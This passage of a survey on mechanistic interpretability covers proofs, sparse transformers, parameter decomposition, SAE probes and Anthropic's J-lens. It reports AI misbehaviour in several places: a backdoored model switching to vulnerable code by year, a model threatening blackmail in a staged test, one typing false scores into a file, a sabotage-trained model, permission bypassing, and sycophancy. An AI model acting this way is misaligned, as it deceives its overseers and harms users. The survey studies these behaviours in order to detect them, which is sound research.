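A shorter proof uses part of the explanation. The head's output is a weighted average, so if no smaller number alone can cause a wrong answer, a mixture of them can't either. The proof can therefore cover 12, 5, 9, 11 by checking simpler inputs such as 12, 5, 5, 11 and 12, 9, 9, 11, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The order of the numbers also has little effect on the network's output, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking each one. The number of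 cases then grows with the cube of the range, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the steady rise in attention from smaller to larger numbers. The table shows the average guarantee across the 151 networks, with the amount of computation rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
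| Brute force | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction for shared inputs | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path from input to output | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate whichever proof we use. The guarantees fall because the shorter proofs take the worst case for each part of the computation separately. Suppose two parts both depend on the last number. If it is even, the first adds 10 to the right answer's score and the second subtracts 10. If it is odd, they do the reverse. The real total is always 0, but a proof that adds the lowest value of each part gets −20, which would require the last number to be both even and odd. The correction in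 the table reduces this error by moving the second part's average effect for each number into the first part before finding the lowest values.

### Errors without a pattern

Some of the loss cannot be remedied this way. The head's attention scores almost perfectly follow one simple pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table of scores with this pattern causes little error. But the table is the product of several matrices, and a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying them. This leaves small errors in each matrix, and no one has recognised a pattern in these errors.

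The proof then has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to a total of around 10, but the worst case is 100, and the proof has to use 100 unless it can show why the errors cancel.

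Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often cancel for reasons that have no short explanation. This would be a serious obstacle to guarantees about large networks, because even a correct account of the main mechanism would leave small errors in every layer. Researchers would then need either a long calculation or a weaker standard than proof.

The experiments support a link between understanding and proof. Shorter proofs needed more of the explanation. The guarantees also tended to be better for networks that fitted the simple attention pattern more closely, though the relationship was loose. The explanation came from one network but applied to all 151. Wu and colleagues later used the same approach on group operations, with less success.

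These guarantees also apply only to average accuracy. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs.

### Proofs about small regions

Hadad and colleagues prove a result closer to the worst-case standard, for somewhat larger networks, but only near inputs they chose. They take a set of images and consider every image within a small distance of one of them. They connect a circuit and the full network to the same input and use a *verifier*, a program that searches for violations or proves there are none. The verifier must prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. In the earlier notation, this shows d(s) ≤ ε for every s in S, where S is the region around the chosen images.

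They compared circuits found this way with circuits that passed the same test only on sampled images. The circuits were made up of neurons in the handwritten-digit task and *filters*, groups of neurons that detect one pattern across an image, in the other tasks.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average parts, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
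| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The proved circuits held everywhere in their regions by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. So the sampled circuits were often missing just a few parts, which ordinary testing had not revealed. Computing time rose by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 18,000, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the largest models. The regions are also tiny compared with the range of images a camera might record, so a claim about all inputs would need a great many of them.

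### Joining local explanations

Even if researchers had a correct explanation for each region of inputs, and the regions together covered every input, they might still lack a useful global explanation.

In a network that replaces negative activations with zero, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, as long as the same neurons stay above zero. Every input therefore has an exact and simple local explanation. But 100 neurons can be on or off in up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and each combination can have its own weighted sum. A full list of these sums would be far longer than the list of the network's weights, and nobody could learn from it why the network changes from one sum to another.

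To combine explanations E_1, E_2 and so on, we need a rule r(s) that picks the right one for each situation, so that

E(s) = E_{r(s)}(s).

The rule that determines when a model switches behavior may be the hardest part to find. One model wrote secure or vulnerable code depending on the year in the prompt. A researcher could explain how it wrote each kind of code and still not know what made it switch.

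Local explanations can also be right in one region of inputs and wrong in another. In the six-part network, v4 alone gives the correct output whenever x1 is 0. On those inputs, 32 of the 64 circuits work, but half of those 32 give the wrong answer on every input where x1 is 1. Someone who had seen only inputs where x1 is 0 would have no evidence for choosing between the two halves.

A subtler problem can arise even if neighbouring explanations agree. Suppose a network represents the date as a point on a circle. Over any few months, we can describe the point's position by a number that goes up by one each day. We can make the descriptions for neighbouring periods agree where they overlap by adding a constant to one of them. But after a full year, the number has gone up by 365, while the point is back where it started. No single number that changes smoothly with the point's position can describe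 the whole circle. An angle that starts again after each full turn can, but the researcher would have to recognise that the local descriptions were parts of a circle. Researchers don't yet know how often large networks pose this kind of problem.

Researchers also can't be sure that their regions cover every situation an agent may meet, and random testing is a poor way to find the gaps. If an explanation passes 10,000 independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of such inputs, which still allows up to about 300 failures in a million steps. If it fails on one input in a million, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of including such an input. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only if the agent's later situations come from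 the same distribution as the tests.

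## Methods that try to assume less

Most interpretability tools are built on assumptions about the network, such as sparse features or a fixed attention pattern, that training did nothing to make true. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training networks that are sparse from the start, or by splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. Others have AI agents do the analysis, which lets them test far more explanations than people could, but more testing can't fix an explanation that starts from a false assumption about the network.

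### Training a network to be sparse

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every entry in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers whose neurons each read from only a few entries. They wanted circuits made of the network's own neurons and connections, without a dictionary or replacement model.

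The researchers trained the models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights, then kept gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited the activations so that about one in four could be nonzero at a time.

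To look for circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each one, they searched automatically for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else replaced by its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86%. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

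One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark.

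This circuit explains why the head attends to the opening mark, which a graph with frozen attention would leave out. But the circuit uses just 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Only some of its parts keep the same meaning across all the training text.

The researchers also tested a prediction based on a second circuit. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If two brackets are open, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the researchers had not used this failure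 to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models, where most weights are nonzero. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% count as interpretable before any nonzero weight has been explained, so the share among the nonzero weights is more informative.

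Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The extra computation would be even harder to justify if neurons in ordinary models are already readable, as Cammarata argues.

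### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

Sparse models would be more useful if they helped explain the models people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with a *bridge* before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge translates activations between the two models, in both directions. The researchers ran hybrids in which one model computed the early layers and the other the rest, and trained the sparse model to keep the hybrids' predictions close to the dense model's.

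The researchers then gave the dense model code with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they calculated how the channel for the type of quotation mark would change if the string had single quotes. They used a bridge to apply the matching change to the dense model, and its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect.

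Two edits in one small model show that some features correspond between the sparse and dense models, but not that both models go through the same steps. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so using one means assuming again that features are sparse and linear. Without a bridge, a researcher has to assume that dense models use circuits resembling those in sparse ones, which Gao and colleagues consider plausible. They suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. They concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

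### Splitting up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* leaves the trained network as it is. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C,

and looks for pieces such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. A piece is part of the machinery that does the computing, so the method doesn't have to assume that each feature is a single direction in the activations.

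Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It estimates each piece's influence on the output, keeps the k most influential pieces and trains them to reproduce what the network does. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list its faults. Each piece takes up as much memory as the whole network, the estimates of influence are often poor, and researchers have to choose k without knowing how many pieces an input needs. Their replacement works as follows:

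1. Make each piece a *rank-one* matrix, which reads along one direction and writes along one direction.
2. For each input x, have a small trained function estimate the importance g_c(x) of each piece, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g_c(x) and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.
4. Adjust the pieces and the estimates so that the pieces still add up to W, the output hardly changes, and the importances are as low as possible.

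Suppose a matrix writes three features into two activations, and its columns are the directions 120 degrees apart used earlier: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). We could split the matrix into three pieces with one column each, or two pieces with one row each. If one feature is active at a time, the network uses only one column piece. With row pieces, it uses one for the first feature, whose second entry is 0, and two for each of the others, or 1.67 on average. The method therefore selects the columns, which match the features, even though there are more of them.

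The preference depends on sparsity. If all three features were active on every input at varying strengths, the network would need all three columns but only two rows. The method would then favour the rows, which mix the features.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested a similar network with five features in two dimensions. The method could use up to 20 pieces but used only five, which pointed in the same directions as the five columns. The researchers then added a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A dictionary could keep splitting such a layer into narrower features, but the new method used only two pieces.

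The result can still depend on the settings. In another toy network, the older method split an output matrix into about 100 pieces, one for each input feature. The new method found 50 pieces that always worked together, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider more accurate. But when they penalised importance too heavily, the new method also produced roughly one piece per feature.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

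In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant pieces. They left out the matrices that encode the input tokens and produce the output tokens, and split the other 24 into about 10,000 pieces that the model uses. Each token required 205 of them on average. Setting the maximum number of pieces anywhere from half to four times the original made little difference to the number used.

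The pieces also made attention easier to study. An attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. In the model's second layer, these matrices have 15 and 48 pieces in use, giving 720 pairs. One pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads. When the researchers removed one of its two pieces, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply. Researchers who study one head at a time could miss a mechanism like this.

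The pieces don't reproduce the model completely. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the adversary searched for longer, the divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25.3 after 160, where 0 means unchanged predictions. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable.

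The adversary matters most for circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without the adversary found six pieces that could produce this answer, four that carry information from "princess" and two that respond to the verb. A search with the adversary kept 150 pieces. The table shows the probability of "her" when the researchers shrink the other pieces in different ways.

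| How the other pieces shrink | Six-piece circuit | 150-piece circuit |
|---|---|---|
| As far as the importance estimates allow | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| By random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| By the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit does better than the whole model on the first two tests because it leaves out pieces that favour other words. It is enough to produce "her", but it doesn't show what normally suppresses those other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw. But the adversary may create combinations that never occur in normal use, so 150 pieces could be too many. They explained only the two strongest routes through the larger circuit. When they changed "princess" to "prince", they got a circuit of 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the 150-piece circuit.

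They also tried editing the model by hand, on a task they picked because the model seemed to have a few pieces dedicated to it. They rewrote one piece so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and its side effects.

In the studies discussed here, the largest language model that researchers have decomposed in every layer has 67 million parameters. Goodfire's research list up to June 2026 includes no title that indicates a larger decomposition. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call its approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but they have yet to show this.

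*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still assumes sparsity and simplicity. According to a comment in the paper's LessWrong discussion, the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The graphs are also still local, since each link measures influence on one prompt.

### Handing the analysis to AI agents

Even if a method finds the right pieces, somebody has to work out what each one does. At an hour per piece, 10,000 pieces would take one person about five working years. AI systems can reduce this labour, but researchers still need a way to tell whether the resulting explanations are correct.

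Some of these systems look for circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small while preserving a chosen behaviour. After training on 12 behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones without further training. For the six with published circuits, it recovered 42 of the 44 components researchers had named. But its circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections, and Khadka reports that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation. People also still have to work out what the components do.

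*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, an agent that starts with the kind of circuit such a search produces and examines one component at a time. HYVE observes the component's activity, proposes what the component does, and writes code to test the proposal by changing the component. If the test fails, HYVE tries another proposal.

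To score the answers, Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 small transformers whose circuits implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. Other researchers had compiled the programs into transformers and retrained the transformers to make their weights look more natural. Khan and colleagues labelled each of the 163 components with one of five general roles and a written description. They tested HYVE with four language models.

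| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

HYVE looks better when judged by its role labels than by its descriptions. Always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got 67% of the labels right even though most of its descriptions were poor. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but often failed to test it properly. GPT-5.4 designed the most sound tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

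These circuits have fewer than two components on average. If HYVE labels each component correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all the labels right in about 9% of circuits with ten components. Even with 99% accuracy, it would label every piece of the 150-piece circuit behind "her" correctly only 22% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE explained eight of the ten components correctly. This is encouraging because nobody designed that circuit, but Sonnet may have seen other researchers' published account of it in training. Khan and colleagues report that Haklay and colleagues, who built a similar agent in 2026, found that memorisation can distort comparisons with published expert explanations. Khan and colleagues therefore left the well-known Mary and John task out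 of their benchmark.

Checking answers against known programs solves the memorisation problem, but researchers have no such program for a large language model's behaviour. A formal proof would be valid no matter who wrote the explanation, but such proofs have worked only on very small networks or narrow regions of input. Researchers therefore need another way to check an agent's answer about a large model.

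### Testing explanations by changing the prompt

One option is to test whether an explanation predicts what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated system that does this. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate AI judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation.

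In one case, a model made an error in code for generating a random number, apparently because the parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and anyone can test this by running the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as the truth, but not the agent's explanation, which may leave out important details or be partly wrong.

They used these results to test whether tools that read activations help an AI system predict the effect of an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original prompt and response and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and three families of predictors.

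The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the text, but almost never showed whether that part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. Sometimes a tool helped, as when it showed that the model expected a random integer between two limits. At other times the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

Most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the tools may do better on more sophisticated behaviour, which the model may represent more clearly. The tools can also suggest what a model believed, which this test doesn't measure directly. Still, it is discouraging that they didn't help where the right answer was easy to check.

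Predicting the effects of edits also doesn't require knowing the mechanisms. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Such a model could be useful for forecasting without explaining its internal steps.

### Agents that act over many steps

None of these studies applied its method to an agent that acts over many steps. Most of the sparse transformers have a context of only 256 tokens, and the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has one of 512, so a 3,000-token web page would not fit in either. Even in a model that small, ten such pages would involve about six million uses of a piece, at 205 pieces per token. HYVE, too, explains circuits within a single forward pass.

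CHIVE's approach would be easier to extend to agents, because it compares how often a behaviour occurs and doesn't need to line up activations from different runs. Testing 5 to 15 edits with 30 runs each would take 150 to 450 agent runs for each behaviour. That is feasible in a simulated environment but could be slow or harmful on live websites. The approach would show which parts of the agent's instructions matter, but not how or at which step they affected its decision.

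Anthropic uses tools that read activations when it investigates models for its safety reports. In recent cases, it has used them to support claims that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate, or knew that its cleanup code was hiding misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcript, so readers usually can't tell how much the tools added. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

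## Settling for partial understanding

Someone deciding whether an agent may send an email may only need to know whether the request is harmful, or whether the network represents the situation as a test, without a full account of how the network writes the email. Researchers who settle for partial understanding choose a few such properties, read or change them in the network's activations, and judge a method by how well it performs its task, so they don't need an explanation that predicts every action.

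This also makes methods easier to compare. Researchers can measure how often a detector is right, even though they have no list of a large network's true features to check against. In 2025 two groups used such comparisons to test sparse autoencoders, and the results helped persuade one group to change its research plans.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs, a method they had invested heavily in. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as detecting deception, the method should already make something possible that simpler methods don't. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included *jailbreaks*, text meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse.

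They compared a dense probe, which uses all the activations at one layer, with a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE features. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

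The dense probe correctly ranked more than 99.9% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts (an AUC above 0.999), even when the prompts were of unfamiliar kinds. A sparse probe with one feature couldn't fit its own training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

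Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. The researchers trained another dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and its AUC was about 0.002 lower than the original dense probe's on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order on unfamiliar prompts rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. A reconstruction can look good on the data researchers have and still omit information that matters on new data.

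*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers started with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For each task, they kept whichever did best on a validation set, as a practitioner might. When they added SAE probes to the options, they selected one for 14 tasks, but average performance on new examples fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

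A feature's label can suggest that the feature works more broadly than it does. For a task about whether a sentence mentions a living room, the researchers found an SAE feature whose description fitted exactly. Used alone, it had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them, because it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all.

The researchers also found that a weak baseline can easily make a method look good. SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of tasks. Their share rose to 19.6% when they could use every token, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token properly too. These percentages match one, nine and four tasks out of 46, so the differences probably rest on only a few tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers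 looked hard for a better baseline.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and corrected the data before training the probes. The dense probe may have done so well partly because SAEs had already led the team to fix this flaw.

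Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a well-known set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences it picked out were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. However, logistic regression could find the bad labels too, though the single feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 features.

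*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results fit a pattern. SAEs do badly at detecting or changing a concept that somebody has already named, since a probe can learn it directly from examples. They do better at finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. On that question, SAE features produced hypotheses that were more often statistically significant, and that human raters found more helpful, than those from prompting a language model or from older ways of sorting text into topics. Errors matter less here because researchers can label the headlines afterwards and check each hypothesis without the SAE.

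That is a real use, but headlines are data about people, and a feature that predicts clicks needn't play any part in how a network makes decisions. Smith and colleagues also say that SAEs seemed as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models in their case.

Sam Marks, who had worked on circuits of SAE features, objected that these probing tests are weak evidence of whether SAEs find the right parts. Even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes, because harmful intent may depend on many concepts rather than a few. Smith and colleagues accept this as one possible explanation. A member of the team replied that the gap was still evidence against SAEs, and that the team had also changed its plan because SAEs had failed at other tasks and had known defects, such as missing features.

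A test with known features avoids Marks's objection. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter, but the test measures whether the dictionary is complete.

DeepMind's team kept using SAEs but stopped prioritizing improvements to them. It turned to comparing models with one another, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. One member of the team said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. In October 2026, Nanda responded coolly to Cammarata's readable neurons, which suggests that he, at least, had not regained his earlier hopes.

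### Words a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method for finding directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples.

Let h_{ℓ,t} be the contents of the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. For each layer, the researchers calculate

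J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t},

where the average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t and every position t′ from t onwards. The derivative says how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer. Multiplying J_ℓ by the current activations, and then applying the model's usual conversion to tokens, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to lead to a word from what happens on one prompt.

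The *J-space* consists of the activations that can be made by adding up a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. To test whether the J-space affects what the model does, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. When they replaced the component for "soccer" with one of equal size for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

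They also checked whether any direction related to the concept would have worked equally well. They took the model's average activations when it was asked about a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, with a change of the same size, did so in 5%. This is strong evidence that the model's reports depend heavily on a small part of its activations.

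The J-space also affects some reasoning. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model being asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6, though neither animal appeared in the question or the answer. A single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, as it would if the model drew on a shared representation.

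Anthropic used the lens to investigate misbehaviour in three kinds of setting:

| Model and setting | Words in the J-space | Other evidence | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, staged test of blackmail | "Fake" and "fictional", before it wrote anything | With these and related words suppressed, it sometimes threatened blackmail | How much its normal refusal depended on recognising the test |
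| Claude Opus 4.6, audit before release | "Manipulation", as it typed false scores into a file | The edit to the file was visible | Whether this representation helped cause the edit |
| Model trained to sabotage code | "Secretly" and "fraud", on ordinary requests | An unmodified model showed nothing similar | Whether the lens would expose a goal nobody had planted |

The blackmail case has the best evidence because changing the activations changed what the model did. It also revealed something the transcript alone would not have shown, since Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in the ordinary test. In the Opus case, an auditor could have found the false scores by checking the file, without using the lens.

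Researchers can also use the J-space to change a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Suppressing 63 words related to those principles raised the trained model's score on a deception benchmark from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement. The rest of the improvement must come from words outside their list or from changes the lens doesn't capture.

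### What the lens leaves unread

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Variance doesn't measure its share of the computation, since a small signal can determine an answer, but much of the computation clearly happens elsewhere. When Anthropic removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

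The same information can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, where anyone relying on the lens alone would have predicted French.

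The lens also shows only single tokens. It can show "prompt" and "injection" separately, but a reader has to recognise that they belong together. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list with "user", "delete" and "file" wouldn't reveal whether the user had asked for the deletion or forbidden it. In roughly the first third of the model the results are mostly unreadable, and even in later layers some make no sense to the researchers. The researchers also don't know what puts a concept into the J-space, or how to tell in advance whether a new task will use the J-space.

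### Studying the system from the top down

Partial methods may be the best we can do if a complete explanation would be too long for anyone to use. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and it seems unlikely that a paragraph could capture everything they do. If it could, the model would probably be far larger than it needed to be.

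They add that simplifying a model leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to interpretability's weak record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, which studies patterns across many neurons rather than individual neurons or circuits. A simple version uses a steering direction both to measure a property and to strengthen or weaken it. They say such work has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has made them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. These methods do not require knowing how the model computes the property.

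The argument about rare cases is good, but it also applies to its proponents' own method. A single direction is an even simpler description than a circuit, and it can fail just as badly in an unusual situation. The direction that reduced how often a web agent invented buttons worked less well when the format of the agent's action list changed. Higher-level methods take less work and are easier to test, but researchers still have to find out where they stop working.

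### The case for continuing to aim higher

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six orientations in the field. Pragmatic interpretability involves judging methods by their results on safety-related tasks, while ambitious interpretability involves seeking a complete account of the mechanisms. The work on weight-sparse models is mostly of the ambitious kind. Its supporters can accept the results of every comparison with probes and still argue that a better detector doesn't explain the model's mechanisms.

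Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for optimism because biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems by studying them at several levels, and networks are easier to experiment on than cells. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a stake in this view, but the point about experiments is sound. Easier experiments make progress plausible, but they don't show that a complete account would be short enough to understand. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

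Goodfire's better argument concerns failures that nobody has identified yet. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively. Testers had felt before the release that something was wrong, but they could not trace the feeling to a change in the model. An account of what the update had changed might have helped them, but a probe for harmful requests would not have.

Marks expects only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from finding such unexpected problems. He thinks more will come from cases where researchers know the problem but can't collect data that isolates it. Suppose a model has learned to give the answer its human judge believes, rather than the one it has computed to be correct. Whenever the judge is right, the two answers are the same, so researchers can't use those examples to train a probe to distinguish them. If researchers could identify which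 internal representation encoded the judge's belief, they could remove it without needing examples where the answers differ.

One reader asked Marks whether this would happen in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. His own example gives some reason for doubt. He and his colleagues had removed a classifier's reliance on gender without labelled examples of gender, but deleting gendered words from the text worked well too. Marks also reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in his team's *auditing game*, an exercise in which investigators look for a problem planted in a model.

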